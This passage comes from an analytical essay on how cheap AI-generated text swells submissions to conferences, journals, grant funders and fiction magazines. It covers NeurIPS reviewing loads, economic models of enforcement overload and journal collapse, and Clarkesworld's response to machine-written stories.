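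The two-hour figure is an assumption, and it may be low. The reviewers LeBlanc and colleagues surveyed reported a median of four hours for a first review, although they were reviewing for journals. At that rate, reviewing for NeurIPS would have taken about 368,000 hours.

The next year could be worse. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an expectation that ICLR, another large machine learning conference, will receive more than 60,000 submissions for 2027. Reviewing them would take 360,000 hours even at two hours per review. Conferences increasingly ask for a reviewer from among each submission's authors, but about a fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions came without one. So even where a conference has such a rule, the number of qualified reviewers grows more slowly than the number of papers.

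Machine learning is an unusual field, though, because its researchers study AI as well as use it. The AI boom has drawn students, companies and money into the field, so NeurIPS would probably have grown quickly even if nobody had used a language model to write a paper.

### Grant applications

The European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions (MSCA) offer fellowships that let researchers with a PhD carry out a project in another country. Applications rose 26.7%, from 17,066 in 2025 to 21,627 in 2026, according to the European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications* (2026). The Commission expected to fund about 1,600 projects, or 7.4% of applications. The same number of awards would have covered 9.4% of applications in 2025.

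A sister programme funds networks of institutions that train doctoral students. It received 1,939 proposals in 2026, up 20% from 1,616 in 2025, according to MSCA-GLOPOL's *European Commission Announces Submission Figures for MSCA Doctoral Networks 2026 Call* (2026). The Commission funded 150 of the 2025 proposals (9.3%) and expects to fund slightly more than 150 of the 2026 ones (about 8%).

A funder has a fixed budget, so it can't make more awards just because more people apply. Each new application therefore lowers the other applicants' chances, even when reviewers have plenty of time to read it. By contrast, a journal that collects article processing charges can publish more when it receives more good papers.

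The fixed budget also makes a flood of applications partly self-limiting. If a funder makes *A* awards and receives *N* equally promising applications, the chance of winning is *A*/*N*. With no penalty, applying stays worthwhile until *AV*/*N* falls to *c*, the price of an attempt, so the number of applications settles near

*N* = *AV* / *c*

If each of 1,600 fellowships is worth €20,000 more to the winner than their next-best job, and an application takes €1,500 worth of effort, applying remains worthwhile until about 21,300 people apply. If AI halves the effort, the number of applicants doubles and the success rate falls from 7.5% to 3.75%. These values are illustrative, and in practice the number of eligible researchers also limits *N*. But the formula shows why honest applicants as a group don't benefit when each application takes less effort. Together they spend as much effort as before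 on the same number of awards, and the panel has twice as much to read.

Each fellowship is worth about €250,000, but most of the money pays for work that the winner must do. A fellow has to take up a post at a host institution, carry out the project and report on it, so someone using an invented identity would struggle to collect the money. A paper mill also can't hand over a finished fellowship as it can a finished paper. Wholly fabricated applications should therefore be rarer than wholly fabricated manuscripts.

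More likely abuses are invented preliminary results, inflated records and plans that the applicant can't carry out. These are hard for a panel to detect because it is judging work that hasn't happened yet. Marginal applications are probably an even bigger burden, because the panel has to rank them along with everything else.

Two studies have looked for AI writing in grant proposals. For the first, *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained confidential applications from two large US universities to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), including rejected ones. Using much the same word-comparison method as Kusumegi and colleagues, they estimated the share of sentences in later abstracts that a language model had modified. That share rose sharply from 2023. Proposals fell into two groups, one with almost no AI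 text and one with AI in roughly 10–15% of sentences.

The team then compared proposals by the same researcher. At NIH, a proposal at the 75th percentile of AI use was about four percentage points more likely to be funded than one at the 25th. The team detected no difference at NSF. Proposals with more AI text were also closer in content to projects the agency had funded the year before. When the team had a model rewrite old abstracts, the abstracts' measured distinctiveness hardly changed, so the ideas seem to have become more similar as well as the wording.

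Qian and colleagues call these correlations. Researchers may use AI most when they write safe follow-up proposals, which would make AI-assisted applications less distinctive and more likely to be funded. If AI does lead applicants to propose recently funded topics, panels will have to choose between increasingly similar proposals.

The NIH and *Organization Science* results both suggest that light use of AI does not hurt an author's chances. The typical AI-assisted NIH proposal contained only a modest amount of AI text. At *Organization Science*, heavily AI-written papers did badly, but papers with scores of 15–30% did slightly better than those with lower scores. The comparison is loose because the two detectors measure different things.

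*LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) covers more agencies but only successful proposals. Naser took 221,425 funded abstracts from NSF, NIH and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public funder, and counted 68 words and phrases that language models overuse. After ChatGPT's release, these markers became 52% more frequent at NSF, 27% at NIH and 54% at UKRI. Abstracts and sentences stayed about the same length, so longer text doesn't explain the increase.

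In the latest quarters, the markers fell well below their peak frequency at NSF and the British funder but kept becoming more common at NIH. Naser warns that the declines may not reflect any fall in AI use, since newer models and applicants may both avoid the old giveaway words. Any estimate based on a fixed word list has the same problem, which gets worse as models improve.

### How much of the growth comes from AI

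Growth has accelerated at each of the three gatekeepers in this table. The rates are annual, so periods of different lengths can be compared.

| Gatekeeper | Earlier growth per year | Recent growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarOne journals, first quarter | 17% (2024 to 2025) | 33% (2025 to 2026) |
| arXiv, September | 10% (2016 to 2024) | 40% (2024 to 2026) |
| NeurIPS | 24% (2021 to 2025) | 42% (2025 to 2026) |

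The number of researchers is very unlikely to have grown this quickly. Boboris also reports that monthly submissions per author rose sharply across open repositories, whereas an influx of new researchers would mostly add authors. Longer author lists could also raise submissions per author, but probably not by much in one or two years. AI is the most plausible explanation for the sudden rise, and it fits Kusumegi's finding that preprint authors posted more papers after they began using LLMs.

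The steepest growth came more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Either researchers took a long time to change how they work, or the newer AI agents, which can run an analysis and draft the whole paper, made more difference than chatbots that only wrote text. The second explanation seems more likely for arXiv, where submissions rose only 14% in 2025 and then shot up.

Resubmission is a plausible alternative explanation for the growth in journal submissions. Publishers count submissions, not papers, so a paper that four journals reject before a fifth accepts it is counted five times. Between 2022 and 2025, decisions on ScholarOne grew by 43% and acceptances by about 17%, so the chance of acceptance per submission fell by roughly a fifth. If authors resubmitted every paper until a journal accepted it, each paper would need about 22% more submissions, which together with the 17% rise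 in acceptances would account for the whole 43%.

The same figures also fit a flood of new papers that no journal accepts. In that case the flood would have lowered the acceptance rate, and resubmission would explain little. Both explanations could also be true, because each rejected new paper may be resubmitted to another journal.

Money and politics also affect how many researchers apply for grants. The Commission presents the record number of fellowship applications as a sign that Europe attracts researchers and doesn't mention AI. Its Choose Europe initiative is meant to attract researchers from abroad, and those who lose funding at home have more reason to apply elsewhere. The Brussels Times' *700 researchers get €210m in extra EU funding to build careers* (2026) reports that the Commission has since raised the 2026 fellowship budget from about €399 million to €434 million. At the same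 average cost, the larger budget would pay for about 1,740 fellowships, or 8% of applications. Larger budgets can also attract more applicants the following year.

Rising AI scores don't establish that AI caused the growth in submissions either. At *Organization Science*, submissions with little or no AI text fell while AI-assisted ones rose by more, and Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI is the main reason for the growth. But suppose a journal receives 100 unassisted papers in one period and 142 papers in a later one, 80 of them AI-assisted. Unassisted papers have fallen from 100 to 62, which means many authors must have switched to AI for papers they would have written anyway. The 42 extra papers could come from people whom AI made more productive, or from new authors who would have submitted without it. Gartenberg and colleagues' incentive test is better evidence that AI contributed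 to the growth, but the effect it found accounts for only a few submissions a month.

### Fraud, marginal work and honest output

None of these counts measures fraud. An AI score describes how somebody produced the text, not whether the research took place. Suspected paper mill output was already doubling every year and a half before ChatGPT, so fabricated papers could be a growing share of the submissions, but no publisher's total separates them from the rest.

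Dahl gives a reason to expect that most of the growth is not deliberate fraud. To use a paper mill, a researcher has to find a seller, pay and knowingly do something wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a manuscript can easily tell themselves that the research and ideas are still their own. The conscience term *m* in the fraudster's calculation is therefore much smaller for AI drafting than for buying a paper, so AI drafting should bring in far more careless authors than new fraudsters. Dahl's example is a manuscript with references that a model made up. The author didn't mean to invent them, but didn't check them either.

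Somewhat better evidence suggests that much of the extra output is marginal work, sound but minor. Editors at *Organization Science* invited revisions for about 3% of the most heavily AI-written papers, compared with 12% of those with little or no AI text. At NIH, Qian and colleagues found that grants with more AI text in their abstracts led to about 5% more publications, but no detectable increase in highly cited ones. Those grants started in 2023 or 2024, so some important papers may still be to come.

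Some of the growth is honest and useful. Among papers that *Organization Science* had sent to reviewers and reached a decision on, a quarter of those with AI scores of 15–30% were invited to revise, about the same share as for papers with lower scores. If a tool lets a good researcher finish three papers instead of two, the third adds to the queue just as a worthless paper would, and an editor who cuts submissions indiscriminately loses it. However, Gartenberg and colleagues found little sign that AI helped authors at institutions in non-English-speaking countries. Editors desk-rejected these authors' papers much more often than other papers, and AI use didn't narrow the gap.

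### Data that would separate the causes

Gatekeepers already hold most of the records that could distinguish these explanations.

| Possible cause | What should change | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| More researchers | Number of distinct authors | Author identifiers |
| Researchers writing more | Submissions per author | Author identifiers |
| Resubmission | How often the same manuscript turns up | Manuscripts matched across publishers |
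| Funding cuts elsewhere | Applicants' home countries | Funders' application records |
| Marginal work | Share that experts think worth publishing | Blind ratings of old and new submissions |
| Fabrication | Share with no real data behind it | Audits of randomly chosen submissions |

Author identifiers are the easiest to use because many journals already collect ORCID numbers, which distinguish researchers who share a name. A publisher could use them to count how many submissions each person made before and after 2022. Matching manuscripts across publishers is harder because rivals would have to share confidential papers, or at least coded summaries of them. A breakdown by country would help explain the increase in EU fellowship applications. If funding cuts drove the increase, it should be concentrated among applicants from the countries that cut funding, while AI should raise applications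 from almost everywhere.

Blind ratings would help fill the most important gap in the evidence, which is the quality of the extra papers. Experts could score papers from 2021 and 2026 without knowing the submission dates, after an editor had removed obvious clues. If the journal now received 42% more papers but no more good ones, the extra papers would be marginal or worse. If the number of good papers had also risen by 42%, the main problem would be a shortage of reviewers.

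Only a random audit can measure the rate of fabrication, because editors usually investigate papers that already look suspicious. Requesting the raw data for about 460 randomly chosen empirical papers would be enough to estimate a 5% rate to within two percentage points, and would cost about $92,000 at the illustrative $200 per check used earlier. A check that catches only half of the fabricated papers would produce an estimate of half the true rate, so the auditors would also need to test it on papers they knew to be fake. A publisher with millions of submissions a year could afford this, and could then base its decisions about checking on a measured value of *s*, the share of bad submissions, instead of an assumed one.

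## How overload feeds on itself

A publisher could use a random audit to estimate what share of its submissions is fabricated today, but that share may change, because it depends partly on how the publisher handles its queue. The calculations so far have mostly held fixed the chance of catching a fabricator, the accuracy of reviews and the supply of reviewers. All three can fall as submissions rise, which can then attract more bad submissions or drive away good ones. Some of these feedbacks only make a surge larger and longer, but others can keep a gatekeeper in a bad state after the surge ends.

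### Stretched enforcement

Police forces, tax offices and journals can't hire investigators quickly. When offences rise, the same staff have more cases to handle, so each offender is less likely to get caught and offending becomes more attractive. Rasmusen (1995), in *Stigma and Self-Fulfilling Expectations of Criminality*, calls this the "overload theory" and traces it to several economists, including Raaj Sah, Joel Schrag and Suzanne Scotchmer. In a related model by Tabarrok (1997), the chance of punishment falls as total crime rises. Each offence therefore makes the others safer, but offenders ignore this because each has too little effect on the overall chance of punishment.

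Mark Kleiman, who studied crime policy, gives a small example in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Al and Bob can each obey a rule, which costs $10, or break it and risk a $15 penalty. The authorities can punish only one person per round. If Al breaks the rule alone, he is certain to pay $15, which is more than the cost of obeying. If both break it, each has a one-in-two chance of paying, so breaking it costs $7.50 on average, which is less than obeying. Each therefore wants to do whatever the other does.

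The same can happen at a journal. Suppose its screening software flags every fabricated paper and 50 honest ones a year. Staff can investigate 100 flagged papers a year, which they choose at random, and they always recognise a fabrication when they investigate it. A fabricated paper earns its author $1,000 on average if it escapes investigation and brings a $1,000 penalty if it doesn't. Either way, the attempt costs $15. Twenty people will fabricate a paper regardless of the risk, and another 380 will do so only if it is profitable on average.

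| | Low-fraud state | High-fraud state |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated papers a year | 20 | 400 |
| Flagged papers | 70 | 450 |
| Chance that staff investigate a flagged paper | 100% | 22% |
| Average return on a fabricated paper | −$1,015 | $541 |
| Fabricators caught | 20 | 89 |

Both states sustain themselves. In the first, staff investigate every flagged paper, so the 380 stay away. In the second, there are so many fabricated papers that most escape investigation. The dividing line between the two states is about 150 fabricated papers a year, where the chance of investigation falls just below one half.

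Cheap generation allows the high-fraud state to last. If each attempt cost $800 instead of $15, a fabricator would lose $244 on average even in that state, so the 380 fabricators would give up and the journal would return to the low-fraud state. A fall in price to $15 changes nothing at a journal that is still in the low-fraud state, so its editors might see no sign of trouble until a chance surge pushed it past 150.

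The example also illustrates two results that Kleiman proved with Beau Kilmer. More capacity can lead to less punishment, because it can move the journal from the high-fraud state, where staff catch 89 fabricators a year, to the low-fraud one, where they catch 20. A temporary increase can have a lasting effect. If the journal could investigate 225 papers a year for long enough, the chance of investigation would rise to 50%, the 380 would stop, and 70 investigations a year would then be enough.

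Kleiman's other suggestion needs no extra staff. If the authorities announce that they will punish Al first, Al obeys. Bob would then be certain to be punished if he offended, so he obeys too. A journal could try this by investigating every flagged paper in one subject until fabricators leave it, then moving on to the next. It would work less well on people who can switch subjects or names.

These calculations assume that fabricators know the odds. *Social Osmosis and Patterns of Crime* (Sah, 1990) models people who estimate their chance of punishment mostly from their own experience and that of acquaintances. Past crime rates therefore affect present choices in the model, and two groups in similar circumstances can have different crime rates. A short burst of checking might end before most fabricators heard of it. Paper mills probably learn faster, because they see what happens to many clients'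 papers.

Overload also affects how harshly a gatekeeper should punish lesser misconduct. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, model two potential offenders and an authority that can investigate only one of them. Each can obey, commit a moderate offence or commit a severe one. During a crime wave, some reduction in the penalty for the moderate offence always helps, because it draws people away from the severe one. When crime is low, the same reduction often does more harm than good, because it tempts people who would have obeyed. A journal with little fraud therefore has a stronger case than one full of fabricated papers for punishing minor data manipulation as harshly as outright fabrication.

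Evidence for the overload theory is mixed even for ordinary crime. Rasmusen reports that prisoners per crime in the United States fell by 58% between 1960 and 1980, while crimes per young person rose by 51%, as the theory predicts. By 1990 prisoners per crime had almost returned to the 1960 level, yet crimes per young person were 166% higher.

Rasmusen's own explanation is that stigma weakens as offending spreads. Employers pay more to people with a clean record because most such people are honest. If courts convict a fifth of offenders and 5% of people offend, 96% of those with a clean record are honest. If half of people offend, only 56% are. A clean publication record could lose value in the same way, and a retraction would then do less damage to a career.

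Richardson and colleagues estimated growth rates that give a rough indication of the odds of getting caught for fraud in publishing. Suspected paper mill articles were doubling more than twice as fast as retracted ones, so the number of retractions per suspected article would have halved about every 2.75 years. This is consistent with enforcement being spread thinner, but some retractions are for honest errors, and the number of suspected articles may have risen partly because more people were looking for them. The figures also don't show whether lower odds of getting caught drew in more fraud, which the loop requires.

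### Noisier reviews

Honest authors respond to a gatekeeper's accuracy too. Most have some idea of how good their papers are and don't waste months sending weak ones to top journals. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, model what happens to this restraint when reviewing gets worse. They make these assumptions:

- Each author has one finished paper and a rough private sense of its quality.
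- An elite journal has room for a fixed share of all papers, and a mega-journal publishes the rest.
- Submitting to the elite journal costs *c*, which includes the delay, and acceptance there is worth *v* more than publication in the mega-journal.
- Reviewers score each paper with some error, and the elite journal accepts the highest scores until it is full.

An author submits when the chance of acceptance exceeds *c*/*v*, the cost of submitting divided by the reward for acceptance, as in the fraudster's break-even rule without a penalty. Halving the cost therefore has the same effect on the queue as doubling the reward.

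In this model the paper already exists, so AI can lower *c* only by helping with formatting, cover letters and revisions. The author still has to wait for a decision, and if waiting makes up half of *c*, removing all the work would only double the ratio. AI also increases the number of papers that authors write, which in the model is like shrinking the elite journal relative to its field.

The table applies their equations to a journal with room for 20 of every 100 papers. In this example, authors' errors in judging their own papers have the same standard deviation as the papers' quality.

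| Reward divided by cost | Submissions when reviewers' errors equal the spread in quality | Submissions when reviewers' errors are twice that spread |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 | 66 |
| 10 | 74 | 90 |

Doubling the ratio raises submissions from 55 to 74. Editors then have to ask their best reviewers to do more or recruit less accurate ones, so errors grow. If errors double, submissions rise again, to 90, because weak papers now have a better chance of acceptance. For a paper one standard deviation below average, that chance rises from 2.6% at the start to about 8% at the end.

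The load grows further when there are several elite journals, because authors can try each in turn. Authors also learn less from a rejection when reviews are noisy, so more of them keep submitting. In an extreme case where authors know their papers' quality exactly and can try any number of journals, they submit only the best papers and all of these are eventually accepted, so reviewing serves only to deter weaker submissions.

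An editor who judges papers accurately can reduce overload at a single journal by desk-rejecting weak ones. In the settings Bergstrom and Gross tested, this leaves authors, reviewers and readers all better off. Journals that share reviewers will desk-reject too few papers, because each journal gets the full benefit of a review it requests, while the reviewer's fatigue affects them all.

In the one-journal model, this loop amplifies a surge but doesn't make it permanent. After a one-time shock, submissions and review errors fall together, but more slowly than submissions would fall without the loop. Bergstrom and Gross suggest this slow recovery may help explain why changes in reviewers' behaviour after the COVID-19 pandemic have lasted so long. They assume that errors rise with load but don't estimate by how much. They also take the quality of papers as given, so researchers in the model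 don't write worse papers when reviewers become careless.

In 2014 and again in 2021, the NeurIPS organisers measured reviewers' errors by having two independent committees review the same sample of submissions. Arbuzov and colleagues report that the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. If each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers, the second would have rejected about three quarters of those the first accepted, so the reviews carried some information, though not much near the acceptance line.

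The committees agreed even less about the best papers. In 2021 each committee chose 25 to 29 papers for special presentation, and only three were on both lists.

Arbuzov and colleagues used the 2014 scores to estimate the size of review errors. On the scale of the table above, the average of three reviews has an error of about 0.9 times the spread in quality, and a single review about 1.6 times. A conference that cut its reviews from three per paper to one would therefore move most of the way from the left column to the right, even if its reviewers stayed as careful.

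But the experiments don't show errors rising with load. The two committees' accepted lists overlapped by 50% in 2014 and 49% in 2021. NeurIPS was several times larger by 2021, but it had also recruited many more reviewers. Both experiments took place before language models came into wide use, so they can't show whether reviewers still agreed as often in 2026.

### Reviewers who stop volunteering

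Reviewers may also do less when their work seems to matter less, which would shrink capacity just as the queue grows. Achim's model includes this response. In the model, the editor sorts researchers by the scope of their projects and decides how thoroughly to review projects of each size. Reviewers offer hours as long as they expect an average hour to contribute enough to be worth the trouble.

Thorough review helps researchers by turning their claims into accepted knowledge. Ambitious projects receive more of it, which tempts weaker researchers to imitate them. Once work takes little effort to produce, the editor has to make imitation less attractive, partly by reviewing ambitious projects less thoroughly than they deserve and weaker ones more thoroughly. Reviewers' time then goes to less valuable work, so they offer less of it.

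Suppose verified knowledge grows with the square root of reviewers' hours, and the burden of giving an extra hour rises in proportion to the hours already given. If cheaper production cuts the knowledge an editor can verify with the same reviewer hours by 10%, reviewers give about 7% fewer hours, and verified knowledge falls by about 13% in total.

Achim proves that once cheaper production stops adding to verified knowledge, reviewers' total hours also stop rising, and both knowledge and hours may fall. The decline levels off if the editor ends up treating all researchers alike. It continues if better researchers' ambitious projects are relatively quick to check, because the editor then keeps using resources to tell researchers apart.

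Achim's result doesn't depend on an influx of researchers, since their number is fixed in the model. It assumes that AI leaves the burden of reviewing unchanged and that reviewers care about their scientific contribution. In Kuhle's model, by contrast, the total amount of attention is fixed and only its direction changes. Achim's proof doesn't specify how far the effort of producing research must fall, so it can't establish whether any journal has passed the threshold. Even past that threshold, society as a whole could gain, because research takes less effort to produce.

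Reviewers have become harder to recruit. They accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, according to industry data from a major submission system cited by Achim. An editor who needed two reviewers had to send about five invitations in 2018 and nine in 2024.

However, the total number of invitations more than doubled over the same period. At the old rate, 100 invitations bring 43 acceptances, and at the new rate, 200 bring 44. Reviewers therefore agreed to at least as many reviews in total in 2024 as in 2018. The figures show the supply of reviews falling behind demand, which is enough to start the loop in Bergstrom and Gross's model. They don't show reviewers withdrawing their time, which Achim's model predicts.

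The decline also began long before generative AI. At six ecology and evolution journals, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. Bergstrom and Gross cite similar findings from several fields and one study with contrary results. They suggest that an emailed invitation is easier to ignore than a manuscript mailed with a handwritten note.

AI may still be making reviewers harder to recruit. Some reviewers for *Law, Technology and Humans* declined to review manuscripts because they saw too much AI text in them. The invitation data end in 2024, before the steepest growth in submissions, so they can't show how common this has become.

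### When acceptance stops meaning much

Good authors can withdraw as well. Bichler and Gopal model authors with genuine papers who choose between a journal and another outlet, such as a platform that offers only automated checks. The value of acceptance by the journal again depends on the genuine share of its accepted papers, and the most able authors gain the most from acceptance. Authors who submit to the journal also have to wait, and the wait lengthens with the queue. The model holds fixed the amount of junk (both flawed and marginal submissions), the journal's review capacity, and the rate at which reviewers accept junk.

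If no genuine authors submit, the journal accepts only junk, so its acceptances are worthless and genuine authors have no reason to return. This collapsed state can sustain itself whenever reviewers accept any junk. Bichler and Gopal concede that this is almost true by definition, so it is more useful to ask how large a shock would push a healthy journal into that state. The table comes from their numerical example, with submissions in the model's own units. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

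| Junk submissions | Genuine submissions to a healthy journal | Genuine share of accepted papers | Fall in genuine submissions that triggers collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 91% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 65% | 91% |
| About 0.68 | About 0.29 | 30% | Any fall |

The healthy state looks secure for a long time as junk increases. Even with four times as much junk, the journal would collapse only if it lost nine tenths of its genuine submissions. But just above 0.68, the healthy state disappears and genuine submissions drop from 0.29 to zero.

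Reducing the junk to 0.4 again would not restore the journal, because no author gains by being the first to return. A temporary wave of AI-generated papers could therefore do permanent damage. Under the same conditions, the loop in Bergstrom and Gross's model would die out on its own.

The example pessimistically assumes that reviewers accept junk as often as genuine work. Editors at *Organization Science* were far less likely to invite revisions of heavily AI-written submissions than of others. Not all AI-written papers are junk, but the gap suggests that a careful journal can do much better than the example assumes. If reviewers never accept junk, the trap disappears and the journal only becomes slower. The model probably fits journals with careless or corrupt editors better.

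Some journals already resemble the collapsed state, such as the HIV care journal that published an article about roasting hazelnuts. But they are weak evidence for the model, because many of them probably reached that state by working with paper mills, perhaps without a flood of submissions.

### The case that journals can hold the line

Gans, replying to Cunningham's prediction that journals would be swamped, argues that editors can sort the queue quickly even if it grows. After a year of trying to produce economics papers faster with AI, Gans concluded that the part that makes a paper good, judging which ideas are worth pursuing, can't be sped up much. A paper written without that judgement looks different to an experienced reader. Gans thinks editors are "able to hold the line" and that AI could help them notice when the human contribution is missing.

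Gans also expects the standard for publication to rise. When computers made statistical analysis easy, economists demanded larger datasets and more convincing evidence of causation, so a paper took as much work as before. AI should have a similar effect, because authors will spend the time they save on whatever remains difficult. Readers who can get quick answers from AI will also have less need for routine published papers. Universities will probably then stop rewarding such papers, which in Bergstrom and Gross's terms would lower *v* and shrink the queue. Gans allows for some disruption in the short run.

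This argument differs from the overload models mainly in how accurately it assumes an editor can judge a paper in a short time. If editors judge well, Bergstrom and Gross's model supports Gans, because desk rejection then reduces the load on reviewers and deters weaker authors from submitting. Few heavily AI-written papers got past the editors at *Organization Science*, which also supports Gans, but part of that success came from extra volunteer editors, whom smaller journals may not be able to find.

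The NeurIPS results are less favourable, because committees that read papers in full agreed on only three of the best ones. A quick reading is therefore unlikely to identify the best papers reliably. But Gans's argument mostly requires recognising papers with no real idea in them, which is easier.

That task may also get harder. Editors who look for sloppy methods as a sign of machine-made work will miss papers like the rigorous but unoriginal AI-agent studies that Bichler and Gopal cite, and the gap in originality between AI and human work could narrow as models improve. Raising standards also creates the problem that Achim identifies, since reviewers must check the extra work.

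### How to recognise a loop

A growing queue doesn't prove that any of these loops has started, because a rise in submissions from an outside cause would look the same at first. Each loop also requires a change within the gatekeeper, which could show up in its records.

Journals can detect diluted enforcement by tracking the share of fabricated papers that their normal checks catch, using repeated random audits to estimate the total. If that share falls as fabrications increase, enforcement is weakening. For overload to feed on itself, fabricators must also respond to the weaker checks, so fabrications would then have to grow faster at journals whose checks had weakened than at similar journals whose checks had not.

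To check whether reviews are getting noisier, a conference could repeat the NeurIPS experiment every year. An overlap well below 50% at a similar acceptance rate would show that reviews had become less reliable. Editors could also check whether authors are aiming higher, for example by sending top journals the minor papers they used to send to modest ones.

If reviewers are withdrawing, the total number of completed reviews, or the time spent on each, should fall. The share of invitations they accept is a less reliable sign because it can halve without any loss of capacity. A fall in submissions from established authors while total submissions rise is a warning that a journal is losing credibility. In Bichler and Gopal's model the most able authors leave last, so competent researchers with modest records would leave first, and a journal that watched only its star authors would notice late.

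The most informative evidence would come from what happens after a surge. Suppose a journal's submissions return to their old level because a fashion passes or a university stops paying for papers. If review quality recovers and good authors return at once, the journal was merely busy. A slow recovery would fit Bergstrom and Gross's loop, and good authors staying away for years would point to a collapse of credibility. A journal can make this comparison only if it recorded how well its reviewers agreed and who was submitting before the surge.

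## Which institutions stop being worth defending

Some gatekeepers have already been through a surge of bad submissions. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld closed to new stories in February 2023 and reopened the next month. Hindawi, a publisher of open-access journals, retracted thousands of articles, and its owner stopped using the name. A gatekeeper's survival depends largely on whether checking submissions is still worthwhile for the people who do it.

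### When checking no longer pays

A gatekeeper is unprofitable to defend when checking submissions costs more than the value that checking preserves. Suppose it receives *N* submissions a year, of which *G* are worth having. Each good one is worth *v* to the gatekeeper, and checking any submission costs *k*. Staying open and checking everything pays while

*Gv* > *Nk*

If a gatekeeper gets 100 good submissions a year worth $500 each, and checking each submission costs $20, it can afford to check up to 2,500 submissions a year. With 1,000 submissions it gains $30,000 a year. With 3,000 it loses $10,000 a year, even though it still gets 100 good ones and its checks work perfectly.

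A gatekeeper can stop taking submissions, and each additional bad one makes that more attractive. The earlier rule for a single check, that a larger share of bad submissions makes each check more valuable, applies only if the gatekeeper lets through whatever it doesn't check.

Combining this with the fraudster's break-even rule gives two zones. In the attack zone, *pV* exceeds *c* + *qF*, so fabrication is profitable and bad submissions arrive. In the withdrawal zone, *Nk* exceeds *Gv*, so the gatekeeper's cost exceeds the value it keeps and it does better to give up. A gatekeeper in only the attack zone stays. Cheap generation puts more gatekeepers in the attack zone by lowering *c*, and the extra submissions then push them towards withdrawal. Guo and colleagues give economics as one reason to expect frontier AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, though they think a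 coordinated effort could eventually reverse this.

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) gives a similar condition for a single submission. A check is worthwhile as long as its reliability, from zero to one, times the difference in value between good and bad work exceeds the cost of checking. If the reliability is 0.6 and the difference is $50, it is worth spending up to $30 on the check. Cao argues that AI lowers reliability because its output increasingly resembles the product of long experience. The formula holds the mix of submissions fixed, so it leaves out the volume effect that mattered in most of the cases below.

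A gatekeeper in the withdrawal zone can close, stop checking, or admit only known people. Those that stop checking usually don't tell anyone. Cao cites an examination of 300 submissions to the ICLR 2026 conference, at least 50 of which contained invented citations that three to five expert reviewers had missed. The reviewers could have looked up every reference, but hardly any reviewers have time to do that for every paper. Schneier and Sanders expect outlets that want to publish only human writers to end up accepting only known people, which would protect the submission queue but shut out newcomers.

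As with a single check, the gatekeeper's own interest can differ from everyone else's, so it may abandon a gate that is worth defending.

### What makes a gatekeeper exposed

Six features largely decide which zone a gatekeeper is in:

- The value of passing to the submitter.
- Verification cost, which limits how many submissions the gatekeeper can afford to check.
- Whether the gatekeeper can identify and punish a submitter.
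- Whether it can charge for submissions, which would recover some of the cost and put off weak attempts.
- Whether it has a duty to consider everyone, which rules out closing.
- Who bears the loss from a mistake, since a gatekeeper that loses little has little reason to check.

Cao describes judges sanctioning lawyers for filing briefs with citations that AI invented. Lawyers now check for invented citations before filing, because a sanction is worse than the work of checking.

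### Clarkesworld

Clarkesworld paid 12 cents a word for stories of 1,000 to 22,000 words, according to Willison's (2023) summary of a post by the magazine's editor, Neil Clarke. A sale therefore brought in $120 to $2,640. If generating and sending a story takes $1 worth of time, a person submitting 5,000-word stories, which sell for $600 each, breaks even if one in 600 is accepted.

The true odds were probably much worse, since Clarke considered the machine-written stories very poor. People sent them anyway because online promoters of "side hustles" told their followers that ChatGPT could earn quick money and listed magazines to try. The break-even formula depends on the chance of acceptance that submitters believe they have, and the promoters had little reason to be accurate about it. A gatekeeper can therefore face a flood of attempts that lose money for almost everyone who makes them.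 Rejecting them all may not stop the flood if new submitters keep replacing the disappointed ones.

In NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023), Clarke says that the magazine had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones in February by about noon on the 20th, when he closed submissions. He expected the month's total to be twice the usual number. Other editors told him they had the same problem, and he noticed that it was worse for well-known magazines that always accepted submissions than for those with lower pay or limited submission periods.

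Clarke also ruled out several defences at the time. Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions* quotes him saying that detectors were unreliable, a submission fee would sacrifice too many legitimate authors and the magazine couldn't handle stories on paper.

The magazine reopened in March 2023 with an automated check that Clarke wrote himself and keeps changing. The software moves suspicious stories into a separate queue, which only he reads. He bans the author when he is certain that a story is machine-written or plagiarised. When he is only 99% sure, he rejects the story and flags the author for closer attention next time. If the software was wrong, he returns the story to the main queue, and the magazine has published some of these stories. A mistaken flag delays a story by between a few hours and a couple of weeks.

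The check keeps the volunteers' queue usable by moving suspicious stories to Clarke, which has added a lot to his workload. He says it isn't meant to save time, and he accepts the extra work because he values giving unknown writers a way into the magazine. In the formula, *k* has not fallen much, but his *v* is high enough to make up for it. The arrangement has survived surges much worse than the one that closed the magazine, but it depends on Clarke's willingness to keep doing the work.

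In *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, Clarke (2026) counts 14,805 submissions in 2025, excluding those that led to bans. The monthly average rose by roughly 130, and the number of stories he suspected of AI help but couldn't prove rose by about the same amount, accounting for nearly all the growth. Only 179 stories, or one in 83, reached a second reading. The early floods of AI submissions were fully generated stories, mostly from outside the United States. By 2025, partly generated stories were becoming more common and the United States was the main source.

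Other magazines have used the same approach. *Asimov's Science Fiction* found at least 294 AI-generated stories among its 1,149 submissions in December 2023, and its editor credited Clarke's tools with helping to weed them out, according to Locus' *Year-in-Review* (2024). Clarkesworld was still publishing at its twentieth anniversary and 241st issue, according to *How Clarkesworld Magazine has endured for two decades* (Liptak, 2026). Nobody knows how many AI-assisted stories have got past Clarke, but a magazine can tolerate a few such mistakes more easily than a medical journal can.

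### curl's bug bounty

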